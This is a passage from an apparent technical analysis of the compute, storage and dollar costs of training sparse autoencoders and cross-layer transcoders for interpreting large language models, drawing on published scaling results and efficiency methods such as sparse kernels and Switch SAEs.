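Eighty GPUs for six hours is 480 GPU-hours. The cost in dollars is uncertain because Goodfire doesn't name the type of GPU and rents have risen. A one-year H100 rental cost $2.35 per hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*. Short rentals cost more. IntuitionLabs found list prices in October 2026 of $3.99 per H100-hour at the cloud company Lambda and $6.88 at Amazon. For the newer B200, the provider Nebius charges $8.50 per hour, according to Asianet Newsable's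 *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At these rates, the harvest would cost between $1,100 and $4,100.

The formula $2NT$ gives 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP for Goodfire's activation harvest, or about 130 H100-hours at 40% of peak speed. If Goodfire used H100s, the harvest took 3.6 times as long as that, even after all the engineering.

Extending the harvest to every layer would strain the disks more than the GPUs. Kimi K2 has 61 layers, so recording the residual stream at all of them would produce about 2 petabytes, and recording all three sites would produce about 6 petabytes. The model computes every layer in a single pass, so the GPU time could in principle stay at 480 hours. But each node would then have to compress and write about 9.4 gigabytes per second for the residual stream alone, compared with 0.15 for one layer. If the nodes could write no faster than they did for one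 layer, the job would take 61 times as long, or about 29,000 GPU-hours, and cost between $69,000 and $249,000. The actual GPU time would fall between 480 and 29,000 hours, depending mostly on storage and networking.

Goodfire then trained an SAE on the activations and used its latents to steer the model's reasoning. The post gives examples of the steering but doesn't report how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activations. It is good evidence that harvesting activations from one layer of a trillion-parameter model is affordable, but it gives no evidence about the cost of doing so for a whole suite of SAEs.

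### What the disks would cost to rent

Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists standard storage in a single region at $0.000027397 per GiB-hour, or about $0.02 per GiB-month. Amazon's equivalent, S3, costs $0.021 for volumes above 500 terabytes, according to Toor, marketing chief of the storage company Cloudian.

At these rates, storing the 20 PiB of the first Gemma Scope would cost $420,000 to $440,000 a month, and storing the 110 petabytes that Google DeepMind (2025) reports for Gemma Scope 2 would cost $2.05 million to $2.15 million. Even at $3.99 per H100-hour, the training arithmetic would cost only about $180,000 for the first release and $600,000 for the second. A customer renting everything at list price would therefore spend more on one month of storage than on all the training.

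DeepMind didn't pay these prices, and any outside customer with 110 petabytes would negotiate a discount. A team could also process a model a few layers at a time and delete the activations as it went, so it never had to store them all at once. The totals are best taken as an upper range for what an outside group would pay to copy the approach.

Cheaper storage classes don't help during training. Google's Coldline storage costs about $0.004 per GiB-month, a fifth of the standard rate, but each read costs $0.02 per GiB. One training run reads the whole dataset, so its read fees equal the price of a month of standard storage. Archive, the cheapest class, charges $0.05 per GiB to read and bills for at least a year.

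Sending activations to other researchers is expensive too. At Google's list prices, downloading the activations for one site of Gemma 2 9B to a computer outside Google's cloud would cost about $12,000 in most of the world. Running the model themselves would cost the recipients far less.

### Storing against regenerating

Lieberum and colleagues justify storing activations on disk by calculating that keeping them for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them one more time. They give no prices and say the exact numbers depend on the model and the infrastructure, but they expect the relationship to hold in general.

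At public prices, storing activations is not ten times cheaper than regenerating them for Gemma 2 9B, the model studied. Running the model over 8 billion tokens takes 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 103 H100-hours at 40% of peak speed, which costs $410 at $3.99 per hour. Storing the activations from just one site costs about $70 a day at Google's standard rate, so storage costs about as much as regeneration after six days, $700 after ten days and $7,000 after a hundred. For storage to cost a tenth as much as regeneration, it would have to be 17 times cheaper than Google's list price at ten days and about 170 times cheaper at a hundred days.

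A company that owns its disks might get near the lower of those two targets. Suppose a disk costs $20 per terabyte, lasts five years, and costs three times its purchase price once servers, electricity and spare copies are included. Storing one site's activations for ten days would then cost about $38, roughly a tenth of the cost of regenerating them. Storing them for a hundred days would cost about $380, around the same as regenerating them. On these assumptions, the claim is about right for ten days but wrong for a hundred. It would be more plausible if DeepMind's harvesting ran well below the assumed speed, as Goodfire's seems to have done.

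Both costs rise in proportion to the number of tokens, so the comparison depends instead on how much computation the model does for each byte saved. Larger models do more computation per byte, since their parameter counts grow faster than the length of their vectors. The table compares four cases at $3.99 per GPU-hour and $0.02 per GiB-month. The Kimi row uses Goodfire's measured GPU-hours, and the others assume 40% of an H100's peak speed.

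| Activations | Regenerating once | Storing for one day | Storage time that costs the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, one site, 8 billion tokens, 32-bit | $410 | $70 | 6 days |
| Gemma 2 9B, all 126 sites, 8 billion tokens, 32-bit | $410 | $9,300 | 1 hour |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, one layer, 3 billion tokens, compressed | $1,900 | $20 | 95 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B, one site, 8 billion tokens, 16-bit | $18,000 | $160 | 112 days |

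For Goodfire's harvest, ten days of storage cost about a ninth as much as repeating the job, so the claim nearly holds even at list prices. It holds at ten days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model whose vectors are 16,384 numbers long, if the team stores them at 16-bit precision. At 32 bits, the saving would be only about sixfold. The claim doesn't hold at a hundred days in any of the four cases.

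GPU prices also matter. At Amazon's $6.88, the six days for Gemma 2 9B become ten. According to the figures in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, H100 rents rose 35% between January and the autumn of 2026, which strengthens the case for storage. But storage may not stay cheap, because the same surge in demand has raised the price of the memory chips used in solid-state drives, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

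Reuse can make storage worthwhile even for a small model. At every site of the 9B model, Gemma Scope has SAEs of two widths, each at about five sparsity levels. If the team had trained these ten SAEs one after another without saving the site's activations, it would have had to harvest them nine extra times, for about $3,700. Storing them at list price would have cost less if the team had finished within seven weeks.

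All ten could instead train at the same time on one stream of fresh activations, so the activations would need to be generated only once. But the team would have to choose every setting before training started. Lieberum and colleagues concede that generating activations during training would be better if they knew the exact settings in advance, or if they lacked disk space or fast disks.

Generating activations during training also limits SAE training to the speed of the subject model. One H100 can harvest activations for about 22,000 tokens per second from Gemma 2 9B, while another could train an SAE with 131,072 latents on 71,000 tokens per second, so supplying a single SAE would take more than three GPUs. With an SAE on each of the 126 sites, the harvest takes 103 GPU-hours and the training about 4,200, so saving the activations to avoid a second harvest makes little sense at list prices.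 The difficulty is then memory, because the 126 SAEs have about 120 billion parameters. With the gradients and running averages that training requires, they would fill 24 H100s at a single sparsity level.

### Replaying a smaller store

A team can also save a fraction of the activations and use them repeatedly. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested this by training SAEs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B with a fixed number of training tokens and varying how many of the activations were distinct. The runs ranged from using each activation only once to going through a small store 128 times. They judged each SAE by explained variance, the share of the variation in unseen activations that its reconstructions capture.

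Quality rose quickly as the store grew, then levelled off. With 1.28 billion training tokens, an SAE with 16,000 latents came within half a percentage point of the best result using only 20 million distinct activations, a 64th of the total. Wider SAEs needed more, and one with 128,000 latents needed 160 million, an eighth of the total, to come as close. The same pattern appeared at an early and a late layer of the same model, in three sizes of Qwen3, and with mathematical text and Python code.

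If the widest SAEs needed no more than 320 million distinct activations for a full run of 8 billion tokens, the store for one site of Gemma 2 9B would shrink from 104 TiB to about 4 TiB, and ten days of storage would cost $28 at list price. The claim by Lieberum and colleagues would then hold comfortably against a full harvest. However, Koriagin and colleagues stopped at 1.28 billion tokens, and the number of distinct activations their widest SAEs needed had doubled when they doubled the training from 640 million tokens. The saving at 8 billion tokens could therefore be much smaller.

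Explained variance is also an average over many tokens, so rare concepts barely affect it. Koriagin and colleagues point out that replaying a store can't supply a feature that never occurs in it. If samples were independent, a feature that appears once in every 100 million tokens would have a 20% chance of being absent from a store of 160 million and, if present, would probably occur only once or twice. It would appear about 80 times in 8 billion fresh tokens. The extra disks might be worth buying for someone looking for rare signs of dangerous behaviour.

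## How the cost grows with the size of the model

Most of the suites described so far cover models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, but developers have built models with hundreds of billions, and in a few cases a trillion. Whether the tools stay affordable at that size depends on how quickly their cost grows compared with the cost of training. If both costs grow at the same rate, a developer who can pay for the model can also pay for its tools.

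### When the share stays constant

SAEs and language models both take about 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token. The ratio of an SAE's training compute to the model's is therefore the ratio of their parameter counts multiplied by the ratio of their training tokens.

A standard transformer has about $12d^2$ parameters per layer, with $4d^2$ in the attention sublayer and $8d^2$ in the MLP. If an SAE has $e$ times as many latents as the activation has entries, it has $2ed^2$ parameters. One such SAE on each of $L$ layers, trained on $T$ tokens, costs the following share of a training run on $D$ tokens:

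$$\frac{6 \times 2ed^2L \times T}{6 \times 12d^2L \times D} = \frac{e}{6}\cdot\frac{T}{D}$$

The model's depth and the length of its vectors both cancel out. On Gemma 2 9B, an SAE with 131,072 latents has an $e$ of about 37, and 8 billion tokens are a thousandth of what the model was trained on, so the formula gives 0.6% of the model's training compute. The true figure is 0.43%, because the model has more parameters than $12d^2L$, partly due to its large vocabulary. Llama 3.1 405B has almost exactly $12d^2L$ parameters, since 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers give 406 billion. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training SAEs with the same $e$ on 8 billion tokens would take 0.3% of the compute used to train the model.

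Harvesting adds $T/3D$, the same amount as training one SAE per layer with $e = 2$. It therefore remains a minor part of the total at any model size, as long as the team harvests only once.

A constant share can still be a lot of compute. The SAEs for the 405B model would have 600,000 latents each and together take 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 63 times as much as the set for Gemma 2 9B and about twice as much as all of Gemma Scope. This figure covers one site per layer and one sparsity level. Three sites and five sparsity levels would multiply it by 15.

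Measured training times fit the formula only loosely. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) reports that SAE training on a single A100 took 2.1 hours for GPT-2 Large, 4.8 for Pythia-1B and 8.2 for Gemma 2 2B. From the smallest model to the largest, training time rises about fourfold, while the parameter count rises a little over threefold, from 0.8 to 2.6 billion. This is only a rough check because the three models come from different families.

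Finding good settings can take more compute than the final runs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports about 300 H200-hours for training runs and sweeps on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, compared with about 140 for five transcoders on all its layers. A team can keep tuning compute from growing with the model by tuning small SAEs and extrapolating, as Gao and colleagues did for the learning rate.

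### What makes the share grow

The calculation assumes that width grows in proportion to the length of the vectors. In practice, developers have often used a smaller $e$ for larger models. McDougall and colleagues used the same two widths at every layer of all five Gemma 3 models, so the ratio of latents to vector entries in the wider SAEs falls from 410 in the smallest model to 49 in the largest. With a fixed width, the share shrinks as the vectors get longer.

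This saving reduces accuracy. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup but differed in size. With 32 active latents per token, larger models needed wider SAEs to reach the same error. Their error also fell more slowly as width increased, so adding a few more latents isn't enough to recover the lost accuracy.

Suppose the number of latents required grows in proportion to the model's parameters. If the model's depth and width grow at the same rate, a hundredfold increase in parameters makes its vectors only 4.6 times as long, so $e$ would have to rise 22-fold. The effect on the share then depends on how much the training data grows. If the model's data grows a hundredfold and the SAE's data grows twentyfold, the share rises about fourfold. If both grow a hundredfold, it rises 22-fold. Proportional growth in latents is an assumption, since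 Gao and colleagues show the direction of the effect but don't give a rule for how many latents a larger model needs.

Mixture-of-experts models depart from the formula less than their total parameter counts suggest. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, but its training compute depends on the 32 billion that are active for each token. Its 61 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers are typical of a fairly small model, so $12d^2L$ comes to 38 billion, close to the active count. At a given $e$, the SAEs' share of its training compute is therefore only 1.2 times what the formula gives.

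If the inactive experts hold many concepts of their own, however, the number of latents has to grow with total parameters. A dense model with a trillion parameters and 150 layers would have vectors of about 23,600 numbers. With the same number of latents per layer, SAEs for Kimi K2 would take about an eighth as much compute as SAEs for the dense model. But Kimi K2 itself takes only about 1/31 as much compute per token to train, so its SAEs would take nearly four times as much compute relative to the model's own training as the dense model's SAEs would.

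### Cross-layer transcoders

With a CLT, depth no longer cancels out. If each layer has $m$ latents, its encoder has $md$ parameters, and a separate decoder of the same size connects it to its own layer and to every later one. That makes $L(L+1)/2$ decoders, and the total is

$$\frac{mdL(L+3)}{2} \text{ parameters}$$

With $m = ed$, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has $e(L+3)/24$ times as many parameters as a standard transformer, compared with $e/6$ times for one ordinary transcoder per layer. Training a CLT takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token if the code does all the arithmetic, so the ratio of its training compute to the model's is $e(L+3)/24$ times $T/D$, which grows with depth.

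*CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open-source library for training CLTs, reports runs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (*Cross-Layer TopK*, 2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base and released one. The table lists parameter counts calculated from the settings of these CLTs, and adds a hypothetical CLT for Llama 3.1 405B with the same $e$ as the Qwen3 one.

| Subject model | Layers | Latents per layer | One transcoder per layer | CLT | CLT's parameters relative to the model's |
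|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 24,576 | 0.45 billion | 1.7 billion | 14 times |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 65,536 | 4.3 billion | 20 billion | 16 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 32,768 | 9.7 billion | 94 billion | 11 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B (hypothetical) | 126 | 131,072 | 540 billion | 17 trillion | 43 times |

Even a modest CLT has many times more parameters than the model it explains. The CLT for Qwen3-8B has only eight latents for each entry of the vector, compared with 32 for the two smaller models.

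Most of the arithmetic is avoidable. In the CLT for Qwen3-8B, only 360 of the 1.2 million latents are active on any token, and the decoders of the others contribute nothing. McDougall and colleagues report that skipping them makes the effective FLOP grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. In theory, this removes more than 95% of the arithmetic for the Qwen3 CLT. Zhuo and colleagues measured a speedup of only 2.9 times per training step, presumably because the GPUs still have to exchange data and update the parameters.

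Sparse code doesn't make the CLT smaller, however. With their gradients and running averages, the CLT's 94 billion parameters for Qwen3-8B would fill 19 H100s, and its 17 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B would fill about 3,500. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s to train the 405B model itself, so a large developer could conceivably train a CLT of this size, but hardly anyone else could. McDougall and colleagues had to spread the decoder weights over many devices even though the largest model they trained a CLT for has only a billion parameters.

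Reported training times are also well above the theoretical minimum. Training the CLT for Llama-3.2-1B in *CLT-Forge* took 17 hours and 35 minutes on eight H100s, or 141 GPU-hours. The formula gives 26 GPU-hours at 40% of peak speed, even if no arithmetic is skipped. The run used only 307 million tokens, and at the same pace, the 8 billion tokens common in Gemma Scope would take about 3,700 GPU-hours, even though the subject model has only a little over a billion parameters.

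The best CLT that Zhuo and colleagues compared leaves 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, averaged over the layers. Middle layers are much harder to reconstruct than early ones. When every layer had the same number of active latents, over 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 remained unexplained. Letting the CLT use more of its active latents in those layers lowered this by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Zhuo and colleagues also report scaling laws for CLTs, in which error falls predictably as the total number of latents and the number of active latents increase.

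Ameisen and colleagues found a similar trend at Anthropic on an 18-layer model. They replaced all its MLPs with a CLT and checked whether the most likely next token stayed the same. The token stayed the same on 50% of prompts with their largest CLT, which had 10 million latents. They tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easy ones. The match improved with more latents, and CLTs did better than ordinary transcoders with the same total number of latents. Ameisen and colleagues consider the initial cost justified because many later analyses can share it, but they say that ordinary transcoders and even plain neurons still produce useful insights.

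### What additional width buys

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic ran the two largest published experiments on width, each training very wide SAEs on a single layer of a commercial model. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 for 40 billion tokens. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the length of GPT-4's vectors. If it were 10,000, the formula would give 8 × 10²² FLOP for this one SAE, more than for all of Gemma Scope. Sparse code could in theory cut that sixfold, to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The team split the SAE 512 ways across their hardware but still lacked the compute to train it until its error stopped falling.

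"Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" reports how many tokens an SAE needed in smaller runs before its error leveled off. The number grew roughly as the 0.65 power of the SAE's width for GPT-4 and the 0.6 power for GPT-2 small. Since compute is proportional to width times tokens, the compute needed to train to convergence on GPT-4 grows roughly as the 1.65 power of width. Doubling the width takes about 3.1 times as much compute, and a tenfold increase takes about 45 times as much.

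Gao and colleagues warn that the number of training tokens cannot indefinitely grow more slowly than the number of latents, because each latent would eventually get almost no data to learn from.

They also fitted a formula for the error of a fully trained SAE on GPT-4, given its width $n$ and the number of active latents. With 32 active, the fit reduces to about

$$0.20 + 1.5\,n^{-0.16}$$

where an error of 1 means doing no better than always predicting the average activation. Going from 1 million to 16 million latents lowers the error from 0.36 to 0.30. By the 1.65 power, this takes nearly 100 times the compute. No amount of width gets below 0.20 in this fit, although activating more latents lowers the limit a little. Gao and colleagues hadn't expected such a limit, and they suggest that part of the activations may be noise or have some structure other than sparse features.

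The remaining error makes GPT-4 worse at predicting text. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activation at that one layer, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

A language model's loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a tenfold cut in compute can correspond to a fairly small rise in loss. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, for example, the rise is 12%. The one-tenth figure does not mean that the SAE captures a tenth of GPT-4's features, or that training the SAE cost a tenth as much as training GPT-4.

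Gao and colleagues chose this measure because the standard one makes SAEs look better than they are. The standard one compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the whole activation to zero, which is so destructive that even a poor SAE scores well. The same SAE scores 98.2% on that measure. The 10% figure better conveys how much predictive ability is lost, but it counts the errors from only one layer. It also comes from 64-token passages, which Gao and colleagues suspect may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

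In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose the number of training steps for the largest SAE by fitting scaling laws to smaller runs. When they split each compute budget optimally between the number of latents and the number of training steps, loss fell roughly as a power law in compute. As compute increased, the optimal number of latents grew somewhat faster than the optimal number of steps.

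Gao and colleagues also used this approach but call it "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. A wider SAE reaches a low error more easily because it has more latents to choose from, even if those latents are no better. Researchers also train SAEs to get the latents and rarely need the reconstructions, so low error is not their main goal. Templeton and colleagues similarly write that loss is only a proxy for interpretability and that the right objective is unclear.

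Most later projects haven't taken this approach. The SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope are much narrower, and Anthropic's largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku spreads its 30 million latents across all the model's layers. Since 2024, developers have used compute to cover more layers, sites and models, so nobody has publicly tested whether the 2024 trends continue beyond 34 million latents.

### Dead latents

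The latent counts in the scaling laws include latents that never activate. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest of Anthropic's three SAEs, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest was 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents, roughly 12 million. OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE was half as wide as Anthropic's largest but had more live latents, because only 7% were dead. The two SAEs were trained on different models, but both teams counted a latent as dead if it did not activate in 10 million tokens.

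Dead latents therefore seem to depend heavily on the training method and aren't an unavoidable result of width. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce their number. CLTs have had the same problem more recently. When Zhuo and colleagues trained one with JumpReLU, the activation function that Anthropic uses for its CLTs, 41.2% of its latents were dead at the end, compared with about 3% in versions that fix the number of active latents. The JumpReLU run also never reached its target sparsity, and they found that pushing towards the target too quickly killed many latents. Finding a sparsity penalty that worked took repeated runs, which adds to the compute needed for every new model.

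The rule that a latent is dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens can misclassify latents that detect rare concepts. A latent that perfectly detected something mentioned once in a billion tokens would almost always count as dead. The rule suits dictionaries of a few million latents, but a team training a much wider one would need a longer window to tell useless latents from those that rarely activate.

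### The cost of finding every feature

Even the largest of Anthropic's SAEs was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues could find latents for only about 60% of them. They checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four groups (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), and found that whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often it appeared in the training text. For all three SAEs, the chance of finding a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents.

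By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Templeton and colleagues add that if an SAE has to see each feature a fixed number of times, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. They think they are quite likely orders of magnitude short of a complete set of features, even for the middle layer. They write that finding all the features in every layer would take "much more compute" than training the underlying model, which they consider untenable without far more efficient methods.

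Calculations for open models support this judgement. Training a million-latent Gemma Scope SAE on 16 billion tokens for every layer of Gemma 2 9B would take 6.8% as much compute as training the model. If the training data has to grow in proportion to width, compute grows as the square of width, and the SAEs need as much compute as the model at 4 million latents per layer. If data instead grows as the 0.65 power of width, OpenAI's figure, they still reach that point at only 5.3 million. For Llama 3.1 405B, with data growing in proportion to width, the point is about 10 million latents per layer, which is fewer than the live latents in the SAE that had no latents for 40% of London's boroughs.

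Training SAEs with a billion latents on every layer of the 405B model would take about 10,000 times the model's training compute under the proportional assumption, and about 900 times under OpenAI's. Sparse code would reduce these figures at most sixfold. A billion latents may be far too many or too few, but the total is so far above the model's training compute that the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number.

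The estimate depends on several premises about features, including that every layer needs its own complete dictionary. The residual stream changes gradually from layer to layer, so neighbouring SAEs probably learn many of the same things. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* tested how well one layer predicts the next. Copying the earlier representation gave an R² of 0.323 (where 1 is a perfect prediction), and a learned sparse map gave 0.587. A method that learned shared features once could save part of the cost. At most, it would divide the total by the number of layers, which for 126 layers would reduce the total from 900 times the cost of the model to about 7 times.

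Another premise is that each concept needs its own latent, but Templeton and colleagues point out that an SAE can describe a concept by combining latents for broader ones. For example, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together pick out New York City. An SAE without latents for some boroughs may therefore still hold the information about them. But a researcher who searches for a single latent for one of those boroughs won't find it, and the case for SAEs rests partly on making concepts easy to find.

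The argument also depends on there being a definite set of features to find. Templeton and colleagues have no estimate of how many there are, don't know how they would recognise a complete set, and wonder whether this is the right way to think about the problem. One test is to train the same SAE twice from different random starting weights, which Paulo and Belrose studied in 2025. If the model has one fixed list of features, the two runs should recover mostly the same latents, at least for common concepts. If they recover different latents but reconstruct the activations equally well, each SAE may be only one of many possible descriptions, in which case there would be no complete list whose cost could be calculated.

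Runs could also disagree because each SAE is too small and learns a different sample from a much longer list of features. If so, the overlap should increase as the SAEs get wider, and the argument for more compute would still hold. McDougall and colleagues included SAEs with different random seeds for some settings in Gemma Scope 2, so other researchers can compare them without training their own.

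Finally, wider SAEs may use many of their latents to split concepts that smaller SAEs already represent. The 1-million-latent SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the 4-million one had two, and the 34-million one had eleven. The larger SAEs also had latents for earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest, so some of the additional latents represented new concepts.

This division could go on indefinitely if some features are curves or surfaces instead of single directions. Templeton and colleagues consider such structures quite plausible, and Michaud and colleagues examined in 2025 how they would affect the way SAEs scale. For example, a model might represent the days of the week as points around a circle. An SAE can approximate the circle with a few latents that each cover a wide arc, or with many that each cover a narrow one. Each extra latent reduces the error slightly, so training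 favors adding more even though none of them represents a new concept.

Latents used to represent a circle are unavailable for learning rare concepts. With $n$ latents spaced evenly around the circle and one active at a time, the average squared error is about $3.3/n^2$ of the activation's squared length. Suppose the circle is in use on one token in a hundred, and a separate concept of equal size appears on one token in 10 million. Training would then reduce the error more by adding a latent to the circle than by learning the new concept, until the circle had about 87 latents. That is a small share of a dictionary of millions, but the number rises quickly with the dimension of the structure. Under the same assumptions, a ten-dimensional surface would take up several thousand latents.

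If such surfaces are common, error could keep falling along a smooth power law while a growing share of the compute went to dividing familiar concepts more finely. The 2024 scaling laws can't rule this out, because OpenAI and Anthropic both fitted them to training error or loss rather than to the number of distinct concepts found.

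## Ways of cutting the training cost and what tests of them found

Training a dictionary of every feature would take far more compute than training the model it describes, so work on efficiency aims only to train SAEs and transcoders about as good as today's with less compute. Some methods reduce the arithmetic for each token, some train fewer SAEs, and others reuse existing ones. Most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. The main exception is code that skips inactive latents, which OpenAI used on GPT-4.

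### Skipping inactive latents

Of the six matrix products in an SAE's training step, only the encoder's forward pass needs every latent. Gao and colleagues wrote two kernels (small programs that run directly on the GPU) to skip the inactive latents in the other five. One multiplies an ordinary matrix by a mostly empty one, and the other computes only those entries of a product that a later step needs. With $k$ latents active, the cost per token falls from $12dM$ to about

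$$2dM + 10dk$$

For an SAE with 131,072 latents, 100 of them active, this is almost a sixfold reduction. The encoder's forward pass, $2dM$, makes up 99.6% of the remaining arithmetic. It can't skip the inactive latents, because the code has to score every latent to find out which ones are active. Reducing the number of active latents from 100 to 50 would save only another 0.2%.

The kernels compute the same numbers as ordinary code, so using them doesn't reduce quality. Gao and colleagues report that a naive implementation can be ten times slower than theirs for the widest SAEs, although their code also divides the work among GPUs more efficiently. The encoder's forward pass took up much of the compute, as expected from the formula, and the latents' scores took up much of the memory. With 16 million latents and a batch of 131,072 tokens, the size they used in most experiments, there are 2.2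 trillion scores, or 4.4 terabytes at 16-bit precision. The extra loss term that revives dead latents can reuse those scores, so it adds only about 10% to the compute.

Cross-layer transcoders can save more compute, since most of their parameters are in the decoders. With $k$ of the $m$ latents active in each of $L$ layers, the encoders' forward pass takes $2dmL$ FLOP per token. Each active latent writes to $(L+1)/2$ layers on average, so the decoders' forward pass takes $dkL(L+1)$ FLOP. This still grows with the square of the depth, but it is much less than the encoders' compute because $k$ is much smaller than $m$. For the CLT on Qwen3-8B, with about 10 latents active per layer, it is 0.6% of the encoders' compute. This is why McDougall and colleagues describe the compute as roughly linear in the number of layers.

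Zhuo and colleagues reached their 2.9-fold speedup for this CLT in two stages. Their baseline took 1.025 seconds per step on 128 GPUs with batches of 8,192 tokens. They first changed how the GPUs share the decoder, so that they exchange only the active latents instead of complete reconstructions. This cut the step to 0.552 seconds, even though the code still did all the decoder's arithmetic. Skipping the arithmetic for inactive latents then cut it to 0.355 seconds. About 70% of the time saved therefore came from moving less data. At these speeds, a run over the 3.2 billion tokens they used would take about 4,900 GPU-hours instead of 14,200. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* likewise puts the achievable speedup from sparse kernels at only about twofold, because the time needed to load weights from memory limits the speed.

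Sparse kernels work best when the number of active latents is fixed, as it is when the SAE or CLT keeps only the $k$ largest scores. With JumpReLU, the number varies from token to token and starts high. During the GPT-2 run in *CLT-Forge*, the average number fell about a thousandfold. Zhuo and colleagues describe a workaround in the CLT-Forge library, which monitors the number and switches to sparse decoding once it is low enough.

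For the single-layer SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, which use JumpReLU, McDougall and colleagues found no benefit from extending the kernels at their scale. They typically trained their multi-layer tools with BatchTopK, which fixes the number of active latents for a whole batch, then converted them to JumpReLU by fitting a threshold for each latent. This conversion can reduce accuracy. When Zhuo and colleagues tried something similar on Qwen3-8B, the unexplained variance rose from 26.98% to 29.04%, because the thresholds were too high and the average number of active latents fell from 360 to 289. McDougall and colleagues fitted their thresholds differently, so they may have lost less accuracy. Zhuo and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the number of active latents for each token and letting the layers compete for them, which left 27.07% of the variance unexplained.

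### Making the encoder cheaper

Because the encoder is the bottleneck, *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) avoids scoring every latent by borrowing the design of mixture-of-experts models. A Switch SAE consists of $N$ small SAEs, called experts, and a router, a linear classifier that picks one expert for each activation. Only that expert's latents are scored, so with $M$ latents in total the encoder's forward pass shrinks to $2dM/N$. The reconstruction is multiplied by the probability the router gives the chosen expert, which lets training adjust the router too. Another loss term spreads the activations evenly over the experts.

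Most of the tests used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters. Mudide and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 for about 820 million tokens. Switch SAEs often reached the same error as TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ largest scores, with about a tenth of the compute. But they needed more latents to do so, which meant using more memory and having more latents to interpret. With the same number of latents, they were worse than TopK SAEs, though usually better than two older designs. The gap to TopK SAEs narrowed as the number of latents grew.

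Mudide and colleagues also claim up to 128-fold less arithmetic per activation, with quality still comparable to that of the oldest design, which uses a plain ReLU. That figure ignores the router, which makes up a quarter of the parameters in use when 24,576 latents are split among 128 experts of 192 each. Their full formula, which includes the router, gives a 96-fold reduction. It also assumes that the code does all the decoder's arithmetic in both designs. If both used OpenAI's kernels with 32 active latents, the reduction would be about 34-fold, because the small experts would leave little encoder work to save.

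The table shows results at equal width with eight experts. The last two columns show how much inserting the reconstruction worsens the model's predictions, as a share of how much setting the activation to zero worsens them.

| Subject model and site | Unexplained variance, TopK | Unexplained variance, Switch | Damage, TopK | Damage, Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 8, residual stream | 1.1% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
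| GPT-2 small, layer 8, attention output | 15.4% | 19.7% | 6.2% | 15.2% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8, MLP output | 21.8% | 26.7% | 13.2% | 19.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, residual stream | 3.9% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 1.1% |

Mudide and colleagues conclude that the design has little effect on the residual stream but does significant harm at the attention and MLP outputs. The unexplained variance rises by a similar proportion at all three sites, between 15% and 28%, but on the residual stream it was very small to begin with. A suite like Gemma Scope would be harmed most, because two of its three sites are the attention and MLP outputs.

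The loss at equal width comes at least partly from duplication. Each activation goes to only one expert, so if a concept appears in activations sent to different experts, each of those experts has to learn it. Between 5% and 10% of the directions in the Switch SAEs had a near-copy elsewhere in the dictionary, compared with almost none in a TopK SAE. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) attributes the fact that Switch SAEs often do no better than ordinary ones to this duplication. It proposes sending each activation to two or more experts and choosing the active latents from all of those experts together. This reduces the saving, since two experts of the same size take twice as much encoder arithmetic as one.

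Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, keep all the latents available but compute them from fewer scores. Their design, KronSAE, divides the latents into groups called heads. In a head with $m$ units of one type and $n$ of another, the encoder computes $m+n$ scores and pairs every unit of the first type with every unit of the second, which yields $mn$ latents. A latent is active only if both of its parents have positive scores, and its value is the square root of their product. The encoder's main matrix product therefore shrinks to

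$$\frac{m+n}{mn}$$

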